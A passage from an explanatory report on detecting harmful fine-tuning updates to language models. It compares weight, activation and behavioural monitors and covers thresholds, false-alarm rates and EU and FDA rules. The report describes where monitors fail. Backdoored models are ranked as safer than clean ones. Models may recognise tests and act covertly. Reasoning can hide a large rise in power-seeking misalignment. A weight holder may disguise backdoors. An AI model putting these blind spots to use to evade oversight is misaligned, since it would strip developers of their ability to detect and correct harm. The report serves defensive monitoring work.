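The score is a / (a + b). If the best fit has a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the score is 0.25. A larger score means the update more closely resembles the harmful reference, but the score is not an estimate of the share of harmful training examples.

| Test (average AUC over four models) | Norm of the update | CANARY (activations) | TRACE (weights) |
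|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data as the references | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Same prompts, compliance against refusal | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Different source of harmful data | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| New data of several kinds | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

CANARY is a monitor that uses probes (simple classifiers) to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. The weight monitor clearly outperformed it here, but Bao and colleagues had adapted CANARY to their own setting, which may have weakened it. They also used the monitors to identify the training objective, whereas Nghiem and colleagues used theirs to predict measured misbehaviour. Neither study tested the other's monitor. Running TRACE on the 468 checkpoints would show whether it can match the seven directions when the labels come from measured behaviour.

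The TRACE score has some connection with behaviour. On 300 checkpoints, its rank correlation with the success of four kinds of jailbreak attack was between 0.72 and 0.93, depending on the model. Setting it up takes moderate effort, since four to eight reference models per objective worked nearly as well as sixteen.

Like the trait monitor, TRACE depends on having the right references. On models with a backdoor, its AUC was 0.232, so it tended to rank the backdoored models as safer than the clean ones. Adding backdoored models to the references raised the AUC to 0.721. Nghiem and colleagues did not test their directions on deliberately hidden backdoors.

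### Harmless training that also moves the model

The false positive rate in the main test may be too low, because all 12 runs that stayed harmless used the number sequences, which changed the models very little. Nghiem and colleagues therefore ran a harder control with stories about extreme sports. Each run used 1,000 prompts, and each prompt had one story that endorsed reckless behaviour and another, written by GPT-4o, that took safety seriously. They trained each of the four models on each version separately with three seeds, for a total of 24 runs.

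After training on the reckless stories, 7.4% to 26.4% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model, compared with at most 0.5% after training on the safe stories. The safe stories still caused large drift in the models. In Llama 3.1 8B, this drift was 72% as large as the drift from the reckless stories, but the monitor's predicted share of misaligned answers was only 21% as large. The pattern across the seven traits distinguished the runs much better than the amount of drift did.

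Without recalibration, the monitors missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2 of 216 safe ones. The monitor for Qwen 2.5 7B did much worse, missing 4 of 8 dangerous checkpoints. All the misses had misalignment rates between 6% and 8.3%, close to the threshold. The control is still good evidence that the monitor responds to harmful content, because the two versions had the same prompts and training settings.

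### Timing and cost

Nghiem and colleagues found that an activation monitor rarely raised an alarm before trouble showed in a model's answers. In the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behavioural change in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in 4. The earliest alarm came 20 training steps before the change and the latest came 10 steps after it. All five false positives were in runs that later became dangerous, so some of them were really early warnings.

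The monitor's main benefit is therefore that each check takes less work. A behavioural evaluation of one checkpoint takes 72 generated answers and two judgments of each, while the monitor needs only one pass over 115 prompts and a few small calculations. But before it could be used, calibrating the monitor took 12 fine-tuning runs and 156 labelled checkpoints per model, which required 11,232 answers and 22,464 judgments. A developer would have to screen more than 156 later checkpoints before the monitor reduced the total amount of behavioural testing. Calculating a LoRA norm doesn't require running the model, but using the norm as an alarm requires the same labelled checkpoints.

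### Where the trait monitor failed

Calibration is worthwhile only if the monitor keeps working, and several ordinary changes broke it. When Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors calibrated on the smaller models to Qwen 2.5 14B, the random forest missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints. On Phi-4, another model with 14 billion weights, it caught all 49 with 7.4% false positives. Calibrating a new monitor on Qwen 14B reduced the misses to 16.4%. A developer can't tell in advance whether an old monitor will work on a new model, so they have to recalibrate it or at least check it against some labelled runs.

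Changing from LoRA to full fine-tuning raised the miss rate to about 22%, even on the same models. The trait directions still ranked the checkpoints well, with an AUC of 0.93, but the scores were too low for the old threshold. The main drift levelled off within 10 steps instead of building up over about 60, as it had with LoRA, so the monitor was measuring a different pattern of movement.

An alarm based only on the main axis of drift made the opposite error in long harmless runs of 626 steps, flagging about 69% of their checkpoints. Adding the number of training steps to the calculation and a long harmless run to the calibration data cut the false positive rate to at most 2.8%, and the alarm still caught every dangerous checkpoint in the long harmful runs.

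The monitor failed most seriously on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began. It never raised an alarm at any threshold Nghiem and colleagues tried. Because it measures change from the starting point, a model that starts out misaligned and stays that way may show little drift. Recalibration did not solve the problem, as the new monitor flagged every checkpoint at thresholds up to 15%. It became moderately useful only when the researchers redefined "dangerous" as more than 22% misaligned answers, and even then it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints, with 10% false positives.

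Weight differences have the same weakness, since they don't show misalignment that was already in the base model. A developer who updates a model repeatedly should compare each version with a trusted older version as well as with the previous one. Otherwise, a model could become harmful through many small updates, none of which looks unusual.

Activation monitors that check users' requests can fail after an update too. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations and requests a model should refuse, then updated the models and ran the same probes on the updated models' activations.

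| Update | Tests where AUC fell by 0.05 or more | Tests where AUC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. This changes a great many weights slightly, but it hardly affected the probes. After fine-tuning, the models usually still contained the information the probes needed, but in a shifted form. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and used the paired activations to map the new model's activations back to the old model's. This repaired all 111 failing probes in a separate test. A developer can therefore treat any fine-tuning update as a reason to recheck its activation monitors, and repairing them may take little work.

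### Harmful changes that tests can miss

Behavioural tests measure a model's behaviour directly, but only under the test's conditions. A small change in those conditions can hide a large change in the model.

Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, replacing a growing share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. Kaplan then tested the model for self-interest by checking whether it would decline resources, access or influence that its task didn't need. The model answered 30 questions, each in six wordings, both with and without reasoning step by step first. Kaplan also used the trait directions of Nghiem and colleagues to read the model's activations. The table compares each model with one trained only on correct answers.

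| Harmful share of training answers | Change in aligned answers, reasoning on (points) | Change in aligned answers, reasoning off (points) | Power-seeking reading, as a share of its full shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

When 75% of the training answers were harmful, a developer who tested only with reasoning on would have passed a model that had become much less aligned when reasoning was off. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. This may be because the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without it.

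Kaplan did not use a weight monitor, but one would have given the same reading in both settings because the weights were the same. There is also reason to think the reading would have risen with the share of harmful answers. When Bao and colleagues varied the share of harmful examples in their own training sets, TRACE scores had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with that share in all four models.

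Small tests also miss small changes. With reasoning on, Kaplan's 180 prompts could reliably detect a change in self-interest of about 3 percentage points. With reasoning off, the answers varied more, and the smallest detectable change was roughly 6.5 to 8 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions, so a test that finds no change should be reported with the size of change it could have missed.

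### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use by asking each model to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Different models respond best to different wordings, so they chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20.

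The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The models were asked directly, so these figures don't show whether a model thinks about tests unprompted or changes its answers when it does.

Some models mention unprompted that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it recognised a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. This complicates comparisons between checkpoints, since a later one may score better partly because it recognises the test more often. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

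The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites a 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers. Kaplan's questions were rated 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test, but the most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others. Recognition is therefore a reason to doubt a good test result, but not always a reason to dismiss it.

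A weight monitor needs no test prompt, so the model has no test to recognise, and it can examine a backdoored file without the trigger. Someone who controls the training can still try to disguise the weights. An activation monitor is less protected against test recognition because it reads what the model computes in response to a prompt. Researchers have found signs of test recognition in activations as well as in answers, so a model could process the monitor's prompts differently from a real user's.

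### What the weights leave out

A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools, retrieved documents and users, none of which are in the weights. In Kaplan's work, for example, switching off the model's reasoning setting exposed a change of 30 points without altering any weights. In another experiment, Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the original model's prompt. The model's answers became no less aligned, but it left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered because it used up its token limit while reasoning. With 100 correct exchanges in the prompt instead, it answered every question. A production count of unanswered requests would have caught this problem, but a weight monitor would have missed it because the weights had not changed.

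An internal reading, like a distance between weights, doesn't show whether a change is harmful. Training on correct medical advice moved Kaplan's power-seeking reading about twice as far as then adding harmful content did, yet the model's answers showed no increase in self-interested behaviour. Without the correct-advice model for comparison, the reading would have looked like evidence of a dangerous change.

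Behavioural detectors can also transfer more easily between models. Lelle's detector, which uses the models' answers, still worked without retuning on the larger model, where the weight statistic failed.

Combining methods helps only if they miss different cases. If a weight monitor and an activation monitor each miss 10% of harmful updates, together they miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same updates. Paul argues that they probably miss different updates, because both kinds of measurement identified the training objective perfectly while using almost perpendicular directions, with a highest cosine of about 0.098. But Paul's adapters changed only the query and value matrices, whose output directions don't directly correspond to directions in the activations that the probes read, so a low cosine would be expected even if both methods failed on the same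 adapters. Counting the harmful updates that both monitors miss would be a better test. WeightWatch combines weights and activations differently, using weight directions to monitor activations.

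## Setting thresholds and deciding when a changed model needs new tests

A weight check makes too many mistakes to approve or reject an update on its own, but it can help decide which updates to test. In a two-stage design, the operator runs a low-compute weight check on every checkpoint or uploaded adapter, then runs behavioural tests on the ones it flags. The operator also tests a random sample of those that pass, to find problems the check misses.

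Nghiem and colleagues' activation monitor had false negative and false positive rates of about 2%. Assuming the same rates for a weight check is fairly optimistic, because many weight monitors do worse on updates unlike those in their calibration set.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 adapters, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A check with false negative and false positive rates of 2% flags 98 of the 100 harmful adapters. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 1,998. Only 98 of the 2,096 alarms, or 4.7%, are real.

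That share depends heavily on how common harmful adapters are. The table keeps both error rates at 2%.

| Harmful adapters | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,800 | 1,800 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 980 | 1,980 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 | 1,998 | 4.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

In Nghiem and colleagues' main test, 213 of the 218 alarms were real, because 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous. A test set with similar numbers of harmful and harmless cases is sensible for measuring error rates, but it greatly overstates how often an alarm would be correct on a platform where harm is rare.

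If the platform deleted every flagged adapter, it would delete about 20 harmless ones for each harmful one, so testing the flagged adapters is more reasonable. The platform would run 2,096 behavioural evaluations instead of 100,000, and each flagged adapter is about 47 times as likely to be harmful as an average upload. With 72 questions per evaluation, as in Nghiem and colleagues' study, the tests would require about 151,000 answers instead of 7.2 million.

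The behavioural tests make mistakes too. If they catch 90% of the harmful adapters among those flagged and wrongly fail 5% of the harmless ones, 88 harmful adapters and 100 harmless ones will fail. Someone would still have to examine all 188 before removing any. The tests would catch far fewer than 90% of backdoored adapters if the test prompts didn't include the trigger.

A developer that checks its own updates has far fewer cases. One release every five hours, the fastest pace Cursor describes, would produce about 1,750 versions a year. A false positive rate of 2% would cause about 35 false alarms a year, or about one every ten days, which is few enough for the developer to investigate them all.

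### Choosing the threshold

Testing an adapter is worthwhile if the chance that it is harmful, multiplied by the cost of letting a harmful one through, exceeds the cost of the test. Suppose a test costs $20 and each harmful adapter that gets through causes $10,000 of damage. The platform should then test any adapter with more than a 1 in 500 chance of being harmful. Testing every upload would not be worthwhile when 1 in 1,000 is harmful, but testing the flagged ones would be, since about 1 in 21 of them is harmful. (This assumes that the test always recognises a harmful adapter.)

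The threshold should therefore be the score at which an adapter has about a 1 in 500 chance of being harmful. Estimating that chance requires labelled examples and a rough idea of how common harmful uploads are. For overlapping groups, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use a rule that weights the two error rates equally, which can lead to a very different threshold. If 1 in 1,000 uploads is harmful, then over 100,000 uploads, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point adds 999 tests, while raising the false negative rate by one point lets through one more harmful adapter.

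A platform with a fixed testing budget can do without a threshold. If its staff can test 500 adapters a week, they can test the 500 with the highest scores. Ranking also helps when a new training recipe shifts all the scores but leaves their order mostly intact. However, if 600 harmful adapters arrive in one week, at least 100 will go untested without any warning, so the platform should also record how high the scores are.

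### Testing a sample of what passes

In the example with 100,000 adapters, 97,904 pass the check and two of them are harmful. A random sample of 1,000 passing adapters has only about a 2% chance of including either one. Even if the check missed 10% of harmful adapters instead of 2%, the chance would be about 10%, so the sample can't measure the false negative rate with any precision.

Sampling is better at revealing a complete failure of the check. If it missed all 100 harmful adapters, a sample of 1,000 would have a 64% chance of including at least one. Repeating the sample every month would soon reveal the failure.

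To measure the false negative rate directly, the platform can make harmful adapters itself, add them to the queue in a closed test environment, and count how many the check misses. This works even when real harmful uploads are rare, but it covers only the kinds of harm that the platform's staff thought to include. The random sample can turn up other kinds if the behavioural tests can recognise them.

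The platform can find more missed cases by testing more of the adapters that score just below the threshold. Suppose it tests 1 in 10 of these and 1 in 200 of those with lower scores. When it estimates the total number of misses, it should then count each harmful adapter found near the threshold as about 10 and each one found further below as about 200. Otherwise it would overestimate the share of misses that scored near the threshold.

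### How many harmless updates to calibrate on

A detector that raises no false alarms in a small test may still raise many in use. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance that it flags none of 50 independent harmless adapters is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is 5% when p is 5.8%. All three detectors built by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues raised no false alarms on 50 adapters, but at 95% confidence this result is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 5.8%. On the platform with 100,000 uploads, that rate would mean about 5,800 false alarms.

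| Harmless updates tested, with no false alarms | Highest false positive rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first row has as many clean adapters as Lelle had for the smaller Qwen model. For larger numbers, dividing 3 by the number of updates gives nearly the same answer.

An operator with no harmful examples can set the threshold at the highest score among the harmless updates. With 99 harmless updates, a new one from the same source has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so the false positive rate will average 1%. But a particular set of 99 may contain no high scores, making the threshold too low. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is no higher than 1%, the operator needs 299 updates.

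These calculations assume that the updates are independent, but checkpoints from one training run are not. The persona vector's false positive rate of 25.5% was measured on 251 safe checkpoints. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 20% to 31%. Nghiem and colleagues resampled whole runs and got an interval of 12% to 42%, about as wide as 32 independent checkpoints would give. A developer should therefore count training runs rather than checkpoints when judging whether a calibration set is large enough.

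The harmless updates should also vary in data, random seed and learning rate as much as real ones do. Some should change the model a lot, as the runs on safety-conscious sports stories did, because a monitor calibrated only on small harmless changes may flag every large change as harmful.

A monitor that learns from labelled examples also needs examples of updates that made the model harmful. Nghiem and colleagues tested this by leaving categories of data out of an enlarged calibration set. Without the three datasets of harmful advice, the monitors missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. Removing the reckless sports stories as well raised the miss rate to 68.0%. Those stories were the only remaining data that had pushed all four models above the 6% threshold for misaligned answers. The monitor for Mistral still missed only 1.9%, because insecure code and harmful requests had also made that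 model dangerous.

### Choosing a reference model and a checkpoint interval

Comparing each version of a model only with the previous one can hide a gradual change, so a developer also needs to compare it with a trusted older version. Suppose each update moves the weights by a distance of 3 and the alarm threshold is 5. After 20 updates in the same direction, the weights are 60 away from where they started, and no alarm has gone off. If the updates were all perpendicular to one another, the weights would be only 3 × √20, or about 13.4, away.

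The comparison with the trusted version would distinguish these two cases. Its threshold has to rise with the number of updates, since a distance of 13.4 would be unusual after two updates but may be normal after 20. A good time to replace the trusted version is after the current version passes a full set of behavioural tests.

For an uploaded adapter, the reference is the base model its maker names. A platform should load the adapter onto that model and check that the adapter works as described, since the weight difference means little if the maker named the wrong base model.

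The checkpoint interval determines how late an alarm can be. Nghiem and colleagues checked their LoRA runs every 10 training steps, which gave 13 checkpoints per run. Full fine-tuning drifts too fast to follow at that interval, so a developer who wanted to catch the drift in progress would have to check more often. Any alarm based on step length needs a new normal range when the interval changes, because a longer interval allows more movement between checkpoints.

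Frequent checks also create more opportunities for false alarms. If each of 13 checks had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 23% of harmless runs would raise at least one. In Nghiem and colleagues' main test, no run that stayed harmless raised an alarm. Developers can learn the rate per run only by measuring it on complete harmless runs. If it is too high, they can require two alarms in a row, which delays the response by one interval.

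### When to recalibrate

Detectors often fail on a new base model or training recipe, so a developer should check the monitor after either changes and before relying on it again. One way is to fine-tune a few copies of the model with the new recipe on data known to be harmful, confirm that their behaviour changed, and see whether the old monitor flags them. If the monitor now misses half of all harmful updates, a test of five copies has a 97% chance of revealing at least one miss. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10%, the developer would need to test 29 copies and have the monitor flag every one.

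Tracking how many routine updates raise an alarm is not a good substitute for this check. The LoRA monitors that missed over a fifth of dangerous checkpoints after full fine-tuning flagged at most 2.6% of safe ones, so their alarm rate on routine updates would have looked normal. Since they still ranked the checkpoints well, a developer might only need to lower the threshold.

A change of model can require more work. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the random forest from smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint, and gradient boosting missed 94.5%. Ridge regression missed only 34.5%, although it was the least accurate of the three on the original models. A developer that changes models often could run a simple method alongside a more complex one and treat growing disagreement between them as a reason to recalibrate.

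Nghiem and colleagues conclude that a calibrated monitor is highly reusable as long as the training configuration stays the same. They recommend refreshing the calibration when the starting model's alignment changes. This did not work well for models that were already misaligned, so those models need a full behavioural evaluation.

Recalibration can also make a monitor worse. If the developer adds every update that the monitor passed to the harmless set, any harmful updates it missed will gradually widen the normal range. Only updates that pass behavioural tests should go into the set, and a fixed group of older examples should stay in it so the developer can see whether the monitor's results on them are getting worse.

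### Who controlled the weights

When a company fine-tunes a model on a customer's data, the company controls the weights, and someone who tampers with the data can influence them only through the training examples. A weight monitor in this setting therefore mainly has to catch accidents and bad data, though the customer has to trust the company's report of what the monitor found.

The maker of a downloaded model controlled its weights and may have given a false description of its base model and training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that models with downloadable weights are often modified and redistributed many times, which makes it easier for one participant to introduce a backdoor and harder to work out who is responsible. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that a file is the one its maker published,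 but not that the maker was honest.

Someone with full control of the weights may be able to defeat a calibrated detector. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test.

A clean reading is therefore weaker evidence that a stranger's file is safe than that the operator's own update is. A platform can account for this by setting different thresholds for different sources. If 1 in 100 adapters from new accounts is harmful but only 1 in 10,000 from established ones, the same alarm is correct 33% of the time for new accounts and 0.5% of the time for established ones.

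The harm from a missed problem also depends on who holds the weights. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluations found that an April 2025 update had made the model excessively sycophantic. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that model is open-weight, with more than 3 million downloads a month, and there is no reliable way to stop people using existing copies. A platform that distributes model files should therefore do as much of its testing as possible before publication, whereas a hosted service can keep testing a version after release and withdraw it if necessary.

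### What the law treats as a new model

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

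If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the one-third criterion in April 2026 and described it as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach.

Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of training data. A company that fully fine-tuned a model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need more than 5 trillion additional tokens to reach the threshold, but Nghiem and colleagues made models dangerous with 1,000 examples. Computation also doesn't measure how much the weights change. Nikolich and colleagues tripled the size of an update by raising the learning rate, which requires no extra computation.

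The Commission considers every update by the original provider part of the same model's lifecycle, however large the update. Providers of models with systemic risk must still assess and reduce risks continuously, with more thorough measures at regular intervals and before key decisions. These guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

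For high-risk systems, the question is whether a change is a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, explains that the main point of comparison is the system's initial conformity assessment. A change that the assessment did not anticipate is more likely to count as substantial. The paper treats both routine retraining on a year of new job applications and replacing the underlying language model with a newer version as unclear cases. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, and the high-risk rules will apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

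One of CERRE's examples shows why a weight measure alone could not settle whether a model needs new tests. A hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to watch for deterioration afterwards. The second system uses the first one's scores to set its alarm level. If the first system's provider retrains it on new patients, the second may become less accurate, but a monitor on the second system's weights would measure no change because nobody has altered them.

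In the United States, a medical device maker needs no new application for changes covered by a plan it has already agreed with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and include an assessment of their impact. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr, the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application.

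The Commission's criterion for modified models uses computation instead of weight change, and the FDA's summary of what a plan should contain does not mention weight change. A device maker could still propose a weight check as part of its validation methods, for example to decide which retrained versions need extra testing. It would have to show the FDA that the check predicts changes in the device's performance.

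The American rules may soon become more detailed. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are on the market. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.
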